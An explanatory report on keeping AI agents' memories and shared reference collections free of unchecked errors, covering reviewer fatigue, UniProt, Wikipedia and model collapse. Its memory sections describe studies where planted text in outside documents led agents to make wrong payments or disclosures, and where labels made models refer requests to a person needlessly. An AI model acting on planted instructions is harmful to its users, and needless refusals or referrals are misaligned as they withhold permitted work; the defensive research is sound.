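
In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that there is a more basic problem than badly chosen prompts. Supervising an agent takes expertise, up-to-date knowledge of what the agent is doing, and a willingness to doubt it, and they argue that people lose all three when the agent does the work. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". The idea goes back to Bainbridge's "irony of automation" (1983), that operators of a highly automated system get the least practice but have to step in at the hardest moments.

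Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Such summaries and plans make the next review more superficial, and developers then train on those approvals too. They present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

Their remedies fall into six groups:

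| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Reviewers write down their own decision before they see the agent's |
| Better-designed decisions | The agent submits a finished unit of work for one review |
| Monitoring of reviewers | Managers plant known errors and count how many reviewers catch |
| Training | Experts regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
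| Roles | Nobody reviews output that they would gain from approving |

The vigilance research supports some of these measures better than others. Planted errors have worked in the laboratory. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a rare letter and added trials that always contained one, with feedback. The students then missed fewer of the real targets. But the benefit went mainly to targets that resembled the planted ones, so planting dangerous deletions may not help reviewers notice a leaked password. The evidence for simple friction is weaker. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which making people wait before answering did not remove the low-prevalence effect. Breaks might help with the decline that Anthropic measured within a session, but its study didn't test whether they reverse it.

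Mitchell and colleagues admit that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems that make them think harder. They also answer three objections. They respond to the suggestion that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts on the person's authority. They agree that better tools and explanations would help, but say these can't eliminate fatigue or replace lost expertise. They reject the idea that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, because organisations need oversight now and some failures are unavoidable in agents that serve people with conflicting needs.

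Mitchell and colleagues' case is strongest on short-term attention, where Anthropic's own data support it. Their case for lasting damage is weaker because much of the evidence comes from students, essay writers and self-reports, and they cite no months-long experiment on people who approve agents' actions.

Auto mode doesn't necessarily conflict with this view, whose remedies include automatic checks and limits within which an agent may act alone. But an engineer who approves only the high-stakes production changes that Anthropic still wants a person to review may no longer know the system well enough to give each one the expert attention it deserves. An organisation that drops routine prompts could use part of the time it saves to have its engineers make some of those changes by hand.

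## Keeping unchecked entries out of an agent's memory

An approval prompt covers one action, but many agents also save notes that affect later actions, usually without asking anyone. These notes make up the agent's memory, which is text that software stores outside the language model and adds to its input in later sessions. It works in four steps:

1. **Write.** While working, the agent picks out something to keep, such as a fact, a user's preference, a rule or a record of what it did.
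2. **Store.** Software files the entry. From time to time, a language model shortens entries or merges those on the same topic, which developers call consolidation.
3. **Retrieve.** When a new task arrives, software finds the entries that most resemble it and shows them to the model.
4. **Act.** The model relies on those entries when it answers, drafts something or uses a tool.

Most memory entries are unverified writes, because they can influence the next task before anybody has checked them.

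### How one wrong entry produces more

Suppose an agent at a water company misreads an email and notes that a supplier delivers pipes on Tuesdays, when the real day is Thursday. It uses the note to schedule a repair crew, then saves the schedule as an example for future jobs. If somebody later deletes the note, the schedule will still contain the wrong day, and the agent may copy it into the next schedule.

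How far an error spreads depends on how often the agent retrieves a wrong entry, repeats the error and saves the result:

**new wrong entries per wrong entry = retrievals × chance of repeating the error × chance of saving the result**

If the agent retrieves each wrong entry four times, repeats the error half the time and saves everything, each wrong entry produces two more. After three rounds, one wrong entry has become 15. If a check stops 60% of the wrong results before the agent saves them, each wrong entry produces 0.8 more on average, and the total levels off at five. Real growth would eventually slow even without a check, because wrong entries compete with one another for retrieval. But the example shows that an imperfect check can stop an error from multiplying.

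### Saving everything, or only what passes a check

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports an early experiment on this with three agents, mostly using the small model GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer 2,392 questions about hospital records, one predicted a car's path in 2,000 traffic situations, and one identified the type of network attack in 1,200 cases. Each started with 100 or 180 stored examples and retrieved one to four per task.

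For the hospital agent, the coarse check was the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. For the other two agents, a language model judged the result. The strict check compared each result with the known answer, as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer.

| What the agent saved | Hospital questions answered correctly | Car paths close enough to the real one | Network attacks identified |
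|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that passed a coarse check | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that passed a strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing on all three tasks, though only barely for network attacks. The coarse check nearly doubled the hospital agent's accuracy, even though more than half of the entries it let through were wrong, judging by the published totals. For driving, the coarse check was worse than saving nothing.

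Xiong and colleagues also tested whether the stored errors were lowering the agent's success. They let the driving agent retrieve the same examples but replaced its saved paths with the correct ones. Success improved immediately. The gap between the agent with corrected paths and the one with its original paths kept growing over more tasks under the coarse check and with no check, but closed under the strict check.

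Deleting entries helped too. With the strict check, removing entries that the agent had not retrieved recently cut the hospital memory from 1,012 entries to 302 and left accuracy at 39%. Removing entries that had often led to poor results raised accuracy to 42.7%. But this rule needs a reliable measure of success. With the coarse check as that measure, it lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

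### Keeping records instead of lessons

Many agents save records of what they did and how it turned out. They also save lessons, which are rules or summaries that a model infers from those records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, argue that a wrong lesson can regenerate itself. The lesson leads the agent to act wrongly, the software records those actions, and a model then infers the same lesson from the record, even if the original has been deleted.

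Their alternative keeps only the records and their outcomes. For each new task, the agent either reads similar records directly or writes a temporary lesson from them, which the software discards afterwards. They tested this with three openly available models on simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. After ten rounds of practice, the average success rates on new tasks were:

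| What the agent kept | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Records, with temporary lessons | 59.9% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Lessons only | 49.0% |

Agents with temporary lessons also made no more model calls than the other designs, at about 9.3 per task versus 9.5 to 10.2. In a more direct comparison, Wang and colleagues changed only whether the agent kept its lessons after use. Discarding them raised the success rate in all four settings tested, by 3 to 28 percentage points.

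The evidence that errors in lessons lead to errors in later lessons is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged lessons whose use was associated with lower success, then examined later lessons inferred from records made while the flagged ones were in use. In most of six settings, those later lessons were more likely to be flagged too. But difficult tasks could produce both the earlier and later flags, and the researchers don't report how many lessons were in each group.

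Screening lessons before saving them had mixed results. When GPT-5.5, a stronger model, reviewed each new lesson on the shopping task, the success rate of the lessons-only agent rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened lessons to the agent that used temporary lessons lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

Wang and colleagues kept failed attempts, while Xiong and colleagues found that saving everything did harm. They probably differ because Wang and colleagues stored each outcome with its record, so the agent could treat a failure as a warning instead of an example to follow. Their simulations reported success or failure automatically. An office agent rarely gets a result that clear, so it would have to label many of its records "outcome unknown".

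### How rewriting turns a remark into a fact

Consolidation can introduce errors even when every original statement was accurate. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, with an agent that decided who could access a system. In simulated conversations, somebody mentioned that a colleague, Alice, was an administrator. Alice later lost that role in a session the agent never saw. Both products had stored her old role as a plain fact, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. When the conversation included the correction, both products updated the entry and the agent granted none.

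Both products also turned tentative remarks into confident statements, while a store that kept each remark word for word did not. Kwon then instructed the model that writes the entries to preserve any doubt in the original, which cut wrong approvals from 45% to 10% without weakening statements that people had made confidently. The instruction doesn't help when someone confidently states something false.

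A second source worked better. When three models could compare the memory with a staff directory, which was always right in this test, they made no wrong approvals and didn't need to pass any requests to a person.

### Labels the model reads and rules the software enforces

A provenance label on each entry could stop an agent from treating a stranger's claim as its user's instruction. The model may use the label to determine how to treat the entry, or software around the model may use it to block certain uses of the entry.

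*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared the two on six current models. Each model worked as a back-office assistant through 60 simulated sessions, repeated with five variations. The user stated 20 details, such as a company's bank account, and another 15 correct details appeared only in outside documents. Thirty more documents contained planted text meant to cause a wrong payment or disclosure in a later session.

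With enforcement, the software followed four main rules:

- It never merged trusted entries with untrusted ones.
- A value the user had stated took priority over any other.
- An entry from an outside document could not trigger an action until the user confirmed it, after which it counted as the user's own statement.
- Withdrawing a document removed everything that came from it.

Motwani took the main idea from Louck's *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026). In Louck's design, an untrusted entry stays untrusted however the agent rewords it. It gains authority only if two independent trusted sources support it or the user approves the specific action.

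The first three columns of figures show how often planted text later caused a wrong action. The last three cover runs with no planted text and show how many ordinary requests the agent completed correctly without involving the user.

| Model | Harm, no defence | Harm, labels only | Harm, enforced rules | Completed, no defence | Completed, labels only | Completed, enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
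| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Labels alone nearly eliminated the harm for four models but not for Llama or Terra. When a request required an action and only untrusted entries were available, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never used them, while Llama used them in 347 of 349 cases. When a model used an entry and had both trusted and untrusted ones available, it always chose a trusted one, so the labels failed when there was no trusted entry to use.

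Under the enforced rules, every model completed 86% of the 105 requests without involving the user. The other 15 requests each required one exchange with the user, one for each outside fact. The number of exchanges depends on the number of outside facts rather than the number of requests, so if the agent used the same 15 facts for 1,000 requests, it would have to involve the user in only 1.5% of them.

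Labels without enforcement led the most cautious models to ask more questions. When the user answered a question, consolidation merged the answer with an older untrusted entry and gave the result the lower of the two labels. This is the usual rule for combining labels, and it makes sense for a new conclusion, but here it downgraded the user's own words, so the model asked again. Of Gemini's 155 questions, 80 were about details the user had already given.

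Enforcement also loses some information. Untrusted entries expired after 20 sessions, and in 1% to 7% of requests the agent no longer had the right detail or had never saved it.

The simulated user is the least realistic part of the test. It always knew the right answer and approved only one in ten planted values. When it approved half of them, harm on Llama rose to 15%. People may do worse, since the testers in Anthropic's study approved 86% of dangerous commands. After a wrong approval, the planted value counts as the user's own statement and never expires. The planted texts were also simple, and Motwani did not adapt them to get around the defences.

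### Why studies of readable labels disagree

Two earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about labels that a model only reads. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on pairs of cases with the same claim and the same later task. In one case, the claim came from the user, so the agent should act on it. In the other, it came from a source with no authority to request the action.

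| What the model saw | Acted without authority | Acted correctly with authority |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, with its source described in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim, with a separate authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim, with every entry given the most restrictive label | 5.1% | 5.1% |

Separate labels let the models tell the two cases apart, while labelling everything as untrusted stopped them from acting. Even with the separate label, GPT-5.4 mini still acted without authority in 33% of cases.

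Kwon found labels much less reliable. In one test, labeling a false entry "unverified" reduced wrong approvals from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. When the entry was correct, the same label made one model refer 74% of requests to a person unnecessarily. A stronger instruction not to trust the entry made every model refer every request to a person. Motwani also cites a study in which readable labels failed to protect several small open-weight models, but enforced rules protected them.

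Motwani's results support the explanation that models differ, since the same labels stopped nearly all the harm on some models but little of it on Llama. The form of the label probably also matters. Zhan and colleagues compared two forms on the same models, and a separate label worked far better than a description of the source in the text. Their labels also specified what the agent may do with an entry, whereas Kwon's "unverified" label only expresses doubt and leaves the model to infer the consequences.

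A company can test whether its current model follows labels, but the next version may behave differently. The software should therefore enforce the labels for payments, deletions and other consequential actions, rather than rely on the model to follow them. Readable labels are still useful for drafts and answers, where blocking every untrusted entry would make the agent much less helpful.

### Why a strict check also discards true entries

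Checking each entry against the passage the agent cites for it before saving, instead of relying on labels, can reject entries that are supported elsewhere in the conversation. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) examined 400 entries that AI systems had written from two collections of long conversations. For nearly half of the entries, the cited passages did not contain enough support. When Liu and Zhao searched the rest of the earlier conversation, they found support for about 60% of those.

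Of the 391 entries that could be judged, 313 were supported and 78 were not. Of the supported entries, 112 needed evidence from outside their citations, so a reviewer who rejected everything the cited passages didn't support would discard more than a third of the true entries.

Searching more of the conversation helps a checker keep true entries but doesn't reliably help it reject false ones. Unsupported entries often combine true statements into something nobody said. In one example, a woman hoped to open a sports academy and, separately, had supportive friends, but the memory entry said she was already building the academy with their support. A checker can find evidence for each part and miss that the entry presents her hope as something already happening.

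Liu and Zhao tested three AI models as checkers, each in three ways. All nine combinations let through at least 59% of the unsupported entries. The combination that let through the fewest kept 94% of the true entries, so the check would reduce the share of wrong entries only from 20% to about 14%.

More detailed checking can cause models to reject more true entries. Liu and Zhao left the entry itself unchanged but asked the models to confirm four additional true details. One model's acceptance rate for true entries barely changed, but another's fell from 97% to 36% and the third's from 93% to 3%.

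Discarding a true entry can do as much damage as saving a false one. Replacing a correct entry with a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points on questions the distortion affected. Removing an entry raised the failure rate by 93 to nearly 100 points on questions that only that entry could answer. The tests used questions chosen to depend on a single entry, so the average effect in ordinary use would be far smaller.

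### What to save, hold back and delete

It makes sense to save most entries with accurate labels and focus checks on how the agent uses them. Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each part addresses a problem these studies found.

| Kind of entry | Save it? | Label | When to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of a completed task | Yes, automatically | Passed a test, failed or outcome unknown | After a long period without use |
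| Something the user said | Yes, in the user's own words | User, with the date | When the user corrects it or it is due for review |
| Fact from an outside document | Yes, with a link to the passage | Outside source, unconfirmed | After a fixed period, unless someone confirms it |
| The agent's own summary | Only with links to all its sources | Agent's inference, unchecked | When one of its sources changes |
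| Lesson or standing rule | Hold it in a staging area | Proposed | If it doesn't improve results in a test |
| Instruction found in an outside document | No | None | Not applicable |

Software should set the labels and shouldn't merge entries whose labels differ. An agent can use a record marked "outcome unknown" as background, but not as an example to copy.

Facts should be confirmed before an agent takes consequential actions based on them. The water company's agent may use an unconfirmed bank account in a draft, but before it pays into the account, an employee should call the supplier to confirm the account, using a number already in the supplier register.

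**Checking can wait until the agent starts to rely on an entry.** The total cost of a wrong entry is its cost per use multiplied by the number of uses. If 20% of entries are wrong, as in Liu and Zhao's sample, and a $6 check catches 60% of the errors, the check is worthwhile when an error would cost more than $50 in total. If an error would cost $10 per use, the entry is therefore worth checking when the agent will use it more than five more times. Since many entries are rarely or never retrieved, waiting for the first few uses avoids much of the checking. Waiting only suits low-stakes uses, because a single payment to the wrong account could cost far more than $50.

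Bank accounts and job roles change more often than street names, so facts about them in an agent's memory need shorter review periods. If the agent still uses a fact from an outside source that is about to expire, the software should prompt someone to confirm it once instead of letting it disappear.

To make the effects of a wrong entry traceable, the software should log which tasks retrieved each entry and what the agent saved afterwards. If someone corrects a delivery day, for example, staff can then find the schedules that relied on the wrong one. In Motwani's test without provenance labels, between 67% and 93% of the planted items that agents had saved remained after the software withdrew their source documents. With labels, none remained. But each label covered a whole session, so withdrawing a document could also delete correct facts saved in the same session. Labelling each entry separately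 would avoid most of that loss.

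## Keeping unchecked AI output out of shared reference collections

A wrong entry in an agent's memory mainly affects that agent's work. In a shared reference collection, such as a scientific database, an encyclopedia or a set of training data, the same entry can mislead thousands of people and programs. Some of them will copy it into other collections, where it stays even if someone corrects the original.

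Biologists have faced this problem for decades. They can sequence new proteins far faster than they can find out what the proteins do, so they use software to predict most of the functions, usually from a similar protein already described.

### UniProt's reviewed and unreviewed sections

UniProt, a leading public protein database, keeps expert work and automatic predictions in separate sections. In the reviewed section, Swiss-Prot, a curator evaluates every entry. *Benchmarks for measurement of duplicate detection methods in nucleotide databases* describes this work, which includes merging duplicate records, reading the relevant papers, checking the results of prediction programs and linking each fact to its source. Software fills in entries in the unreviewed section, TrEMBL.

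In January 2026, UniProt's reviewed section had 574,627 entries and its unreviewed section had 202,556,314, so curators had reviewed fewer than 0.3% of all entries (UniProt, 2026). By 4 November, the reviewed section had grown to 576,073 entries (UniProt, 2026, release statistics). At that rate, reviewing the rest would take more than 100,000 years. Curators also spend time updating old entries, but no realistic increase in staff would close the gap.

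A UniProt entry can be marked "reviewed" even if no laboratory has tested the protein. For 67% of reviewed entries, curators infer that the protein exists from its similarity to related proteins. UniProt therefore also labels individual facts within each entry. According to *Solving the Problem*, each data item has a tag that identifies its source or method, so readers can tell which facts came from a curator and which from a program.

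The tags use a standard set of evidence codes, which record the type of evidence and whether a person or a program drew the conclusion. Gene Ontology's *Guide to GO Evidence Codes* explains a closely related set. One code means a curator inferred a protein's function from key parts of its sequence, and another means software assigned the function without a curator's judgement. The guide warns that the codes do not measure quality, so a careless experiment still gets an experimental code.

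Much of the unreviewed section derives from the reviewed one. Curators write rules that assign a described protein's properties to other members of its family, and software generates more such rules. *UniProt* (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 2022 the two sets of rules together supplied information for 121 million unreviewed entries, or 53.4% of them. A mistake in one rule can therefore spread to many entries. But the software reapplies the curators' rules at every release, so correcting one of them also updates the entries that depend on it.

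### Error rates in curated and automatic databases

*Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) measured how often four databases listed the wrong function for enzymes. It examined 7,255 sequences that the databases had assigned to 37 enzyme families that laboratories had studied thoroughly. An assignment counted as an error if the sequence did not match the known patterns of either its broad group or its family, lacked a part needed for the reaction, or scored too low on a statistical model of the family.

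The 37 families belong to six broad groups, and Swiss-Prot's average error rate was at or near zero in four of them. In the three databases that relied mostly on software, including TrEMBL, the averages ranged from a few percent to 63%, depending on the group. For ten families, more than 80% of the entries in at least one database were wrong.

The errors also became more common. In GenBank NR, one of the automatic databases, almost none of the sequences submitted in 1993 for these families were labeled with the wrong function, but about 40% of those submitted in 2005 were. Few were corrected. When Schnoes and colleagues rechecked a random 111 of the 1,112 wrong entries they had found there, 107 still listed the same wrong function, three listed the right one, and one no longer listed any.

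About 85% of the errors in GenBank NR were overpredictions, in which the entry was more specific than the evidence supported. For example, an entry might name one particular reaction when the sequence clearly belonged only to a broad group of enzymes. A database could avoid many of these errors without human review by having the software name only the broad group when the evidence doesn't support anything more specific.

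The study doesn't show how much of the difference between databases is due to curation. Curators tend to choose proteins with published experiments, and those proteins would also be easier for software to label. The same problem affects Meta's comparison of low-risk code changes with riskier ones. Curated entries can also be wrong. GenBank NR and Swiss-Prot listed the same wrong function for one soybean protein, although a published experiment had identified the right one.

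More recent studies have also found high error rates, but in much narrower samples. Rembeza and Engqvist (2021), in *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, tested 122 proteins from a single class of enzymes in the lab and inferred that at least 78% of the class may have the wrong label. *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN* later ran a new prediction tool on the same class. The tool did not give the expected label to 86% of the sequences in data from 2017 and 90% in data from 2019, although the tool could be wrong. Because both results come from one little-studied class, they can't be used to estimate the average error rate across a whole database.

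*Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc* reports that curators renamed an average of 25.6% of each organism's proteins in BioCyc, a collection of databases on individual organisms. They gave about 13% of proteins a name with more information about their function. For a cholera bacterium with 3,569 proteins, that would be about 460. This isn't an error rate, because some of the old names were vague rather than wrong.

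### How UniProt handles names predicted by AI

Since 2022, UniProt has used ProtNLM, a Google language model that generates a protein's name from its sequence. UniProt uses it only for unreviewed proteins that its other automatic systems couldn't name (EMBL-EBI, *Natural language processing for rapid protein annotation*). By late 2024, ProtNLM had named more than 28 million proteins previously listed as "uncharacterized" (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, 2024, *UniProt*).

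Readers can look up which names came from ProtNLM, but they can't as easily find out how reliable each one is. The model gives every name a score between 0 and 1, and UniProt leaves out names that score below 0.2, as *Functional annotation of a divergent genome using sequence and structure-based similarity* explains. In UniProt's *How artificial intelligence can help us annotate protein names* (2022), Andreea Gane of Google Research says that the score appeared in a separate online tool and not on the protein's page, so a name that scored 0.21 looked the same on that page as one that scored 0.99.

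The 0.2 threshold removes many doubtful names. *Functional annotation of a divergent genome* compared ProtNLM with another method on one organism's genes. The two gave different results for 1,009 genes, and for 639 of them ProtNLM's score was too low for UniProt to use the name. But two methods can agree on a wrong name, so this doesn't show how accurate the remaining names are.

Nobody has published an error rate for the ProtNLM names in UniProt, and it would be hard to measure. Gane points out that a protein can have several correct names, and that for little-known proteins even an expert may be unable to tell whether a prediction is right. *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* checked similar tools' predictions for more than 450 poorly understood proteins of the bacterium *E. coli*. The tools mostly failed to find new functions and made basic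 logic errors that human curators avoid.

ProtNLM's developers also trained it partly on names from the unreviewed section, after removing or standardising those they considered unsuitable. Any wrong names they missed could reappear as predictions for other proteins. The developers have since adopted stricter criteria for choosing training names.

UniProt is more careful with contributions from outside scientists. A curator reviewed every one of the 3,967 it had received by 2024. Bateman and colleagues are also exploring whether language models could draft entries from a scientific paper and send them to the paper's authors to check. The authors can check these drafts faster than anyone else, but this only works if they reply.

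UniProt (2025) announced that, from January 2026, its database would keep unreviewed entries only if they come from a representative set of organisms or have important additional data, such as an experimental result. The whole database had about 246 million entries in mid-2024 and 203 million in January 2026. The main purpose of the limit is to remove near-duplicates, so it makes the collection smaller without necessarily making it more accurate.

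### Review before publication on Wikipedia

On most language editions of Wikipedia, an edit appears immediately and volunteers remove bad ones afterwards. Some editions use a system called FlaggedRevs, which holds edits by new or anonymous users until a volunteer approves them. Until then, readers see the last approved version. Edits by trusted users appear at once. On German Wikipedia, users with an account become trusted automatically after at least 300 edits, 30 of them with comments.

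Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied 17 language editions for the 12 months before and after each one introduced the system. They used an interrupted time series, which estimates whether a trend shifts when a change is made. They counted an edit as bad if another user reversed it. Because the editions differ so much in size, the table gives the changes in standard deviations, which are based on how much each edition's monthly figures normally vary.

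| Editors | Bad edits that readers could see | All edits |
|---|---|---|
| Without an account | −1.78 | −0.63 |
| With a new account, first edit | −1.76 | No change |
| Returning, with an account | −0.35 (not significant) | −0.29 (not significant) |
| Everyone | −1.27 | −0.32 (not significant) |

Far fewer bad edits reached readers, but the edits people submitted were no better. Other users reversed about the same share as before. The system reduced visible errors by holding bad edits back from readers, and volunteers still had to deal with all of them.

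The effect on contributors was small. People without accounts made fewer edits, and newcomers were slightly less likely to return. About 67% of new account holders whose first edits never appeared came back within 60 days, and this share fell by about 2% after the change. Tran and colleagues could reliably detect only shifts of about 0.4 standard deviations or more in the monthly figures, so they may have missed a modest overall decline in editing.

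The system also takes a lot of volunteer time. German Wikipedia had 19,994 users who could approve edits, and anonymous edits waited a median of two hours. Russian Wikipedia had 2,422, and the median wait was more than 13 days. A correction to a wrong date or dose waits as long as vandalism does. In 2017 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, stopped new editions from adopting the system because of technical problems and staffing costs.

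These results may not carry over to AI-written text. FlaggedRevs reviewers look mainly for vandalism and obvious mistakes, whereas AI errors often look plausible. The study's counts also necessarily exclude errors that nobody noticed.

### Wikipedia's rules on AI-written text

English Wikipedia chose to prohibit most AI-written text instead of reviewing it. In 2025 its editors adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that many editors regarded this guideline as a placeholder. On 20 March 2026 they extended it to existing articles, in a vote that Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles* reports as 40 to 2.

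Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) describes two exceptions to the ban. Editors may use a model for translation, and to suggest basic corrections to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. German Wikipedia has a broader ban, which almost two-thirds of participants supported, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

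Volunteers' workload was one reason for English Wikipedia's rule. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an editor who said that reports about AI text were overwhelming volunteers. Anyone can generate an article in seconds, but a volunteer may need an hour to check its sources. A ban lets volunteers remove such text without first proving that it contains errors.

No data show whether the bans have reduced errors, and compliance is difficult to measure. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that when Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains new editors, spot-checked their work in 2025, its staff found more and more text with typical signs of AI, such as bold words or bulleted lists in odd places, although AI use wasn't always a problem. Because anyone can remove those signs, a drop in suspicious text could mean either that people were obeying the bans or that they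 were hiding their AI use better.

### Training models on AI output

Training data is a shared collection too, and the output of one model often ends up in the data for the next. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) summarises research by Shumailov and colleagues (2024) and others, who found that models get worse when each generation trains only on the previous one's output. They call this model collapse.

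A simple case shows how it works. Suppose a program estimates the average and the spread of people's heights from n measurements, then generates n artificial heights from those estimates. A second program makes its own estimates from the artificial heights, and so on. A limited sample usually misses the most extreme values, so with the standard formula for the spread (the variance), each generation's estimate is on average slightly too small:

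**expected variance after T generations = (1 − 1/n)^T × original variance**

With 100 heights per generation, the variance falls to about 37% of the original after 100 generations. Very tall and very short people practically disappear from the data. A language model would similarly lose rare facts, unusual phrasing and minority languages.

Including some real data prevents this. By the same calculation, if 1% of each generation's heights are real measurements, the variance eventually levels off at about 66% of the original instead of falling towards zero. With 10%, it levels off at about 95%. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, proves for a similar statistical model that collapse is unavoidable when artificial data fully replaces real data, and that keeping even 1% real data fundamentally changes the outcome. Language models are far more complicated, so these percentages don't show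 how much real text they need.

Checking artificial data before training also helps. For example, a developer might keep only the generated programs that pass their tests. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked subset of artificial data worked much better than unchecked artificial data, and sometimes better than the full set of human-written data.

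However, the check has to be good. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* analyses a simple statistical model and finds that whether filtering improves the next generation depends on the amount of synthetic data, how strict the filter is and how biased the checker is. Strict filtering removes random errors, but it also pulls the model towards the checker's biases. If a checker always accepts a particular false claim, filtering will keep that claim in the data however many other examples it rejects.

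### Companies' internal documents

The same process could in theory damage a company's internal documents, as employees and AI tools write new reports based on old ones that nobody checked. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) reports that the management professors Matthias Holweg and Thomas Davenport call this "knowledge decay", but that no controlled study has tested the idea.

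The main figures come from a survey of 1,150 US workers, 41% of whom said they had received poor AI-generated work in the previous month. They estimated that each case took nearly two hours to deal with. The survey didn't measure how many errors entered shared documents or how far those errors spread. A company could find out more by tracing a random sample of figures in its recent reports back to their original sources.

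### Choosing between a ban, a separate section, a label and review

To compare the four measures, suppose a shared collection receives 1,000 AI-written entries, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers take six minutes per entry, catch 80% of the wrong ones and reject 5% of the right ones. With a separate section, reviewers check only the 100 most-used entries and move those that pass into the main section. A ban stops 80% of the entries, and contributors submit the other 20% without saying that AI wrote them.

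| Measure | Hours of review | Right entries in the main section | Right entries lost | Wrong entries in the main section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 900 | 0 | 100 |
| Label | 0 | 900 | 0 | 100, marked "unchecked" |
| Separate section | 10 | about 86 | 0 | 2 |
| Review before publication | 100 | 855 | 45 | 20 |
| Ban | 0 | 180 | 720 | 20 |

The ban and the review let through the same number of wrong entries, but after a ban one AI-written entry in ten is wrong, compared with about one in 44 after review. The ban's advantage is that it saves 100 hours, minus the time volunteers spend enforcing it. A ban makes sense when submissions are unlimited and reviewers are scarce, as on Wikipedia. A company that controls its own AI agents has less reason to choose a ban and lose 720 good entries.

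A separate section for unreviewed entries prevents the most errors per hour of review, because reviewers choose which entries to check. It suits collections in which software produces most of the content. The unreviewed section keeps 814 correct entries available, but also 98 wrong ones, and people will use it whenever the main section doesn't have what they need. Programs that copy from the collection should therefore use only reviewed entries by default.

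Labeling takes the least work but removes no errors by itself. Labels help programs more than people, since a program can reliably exclude every entry marked "unchecked", while most readers never open a source link. Software also needs labels to sort entries into a separate section.

Review before publication keeps most good entries and suits collections with enough reviewers to keep the wait short. If the wait grows to days or weeks, maintainers can review the most-used pages first and let trusted contributors publish directly, as FlaggedRevs does.

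All four measures apply only to new entries. Each copied entry also needs a link to its original, and software should regularly compare the two to deal with errors that have already spread. UniProt's rules do something similar for the entries that depend on them.

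## Measuring whether fewer checks let more errors through

A team that checks fewer outputs also finds fewer errors, so its recorded errors can fall even as more errors get through. The team from the earlier examples has 400 outputs a week, 20 of them wrong, and its reviewers catch 80% of the errors in what they check. While they check everything, they record 16 errors a week. If they then check only 100 outputs, and a faulty model update doubles the number of errors to 40, spread evenly, the checked outputs will contain ten errors and the reviewers will record eight. Recorded errors would fall by half, while escaped errors would rise from four to 32.

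Dividing by the outputs checked instead of the outputs produced would expose this change, since the rate would rise from 4% to 8%. But it would miss new errors in outputs that nobody checks, so somebody has to look at some of those too. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, sets a good standard for comparing two ways of working, in which independent auditors review finished work from both without knowing which is which.

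### Running the tiers silently first

In a silent trial, software assigns each output to a tier, but reviewers, who don't see the tiers, still check everything. The team then counts the errors reviewers found in outputs that would have skipped review. In four weeks the team above would check 1,600 outputs, 1,200 of them in the low tier. If reviewers found 12 errors among the 1,200, skipping review for that tier would have let 12 more errors through. The team doesn't need to correct this count for errors reviewers missed, because those get through either way.

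Hospitals test AI on live cases this way. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether a blockage is causing an infant's swollen kidney. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random case with a blockage above a random case without one, was 0.90 in development. On new patients it fell to 0.50, no better than chance. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two more silent datasets.

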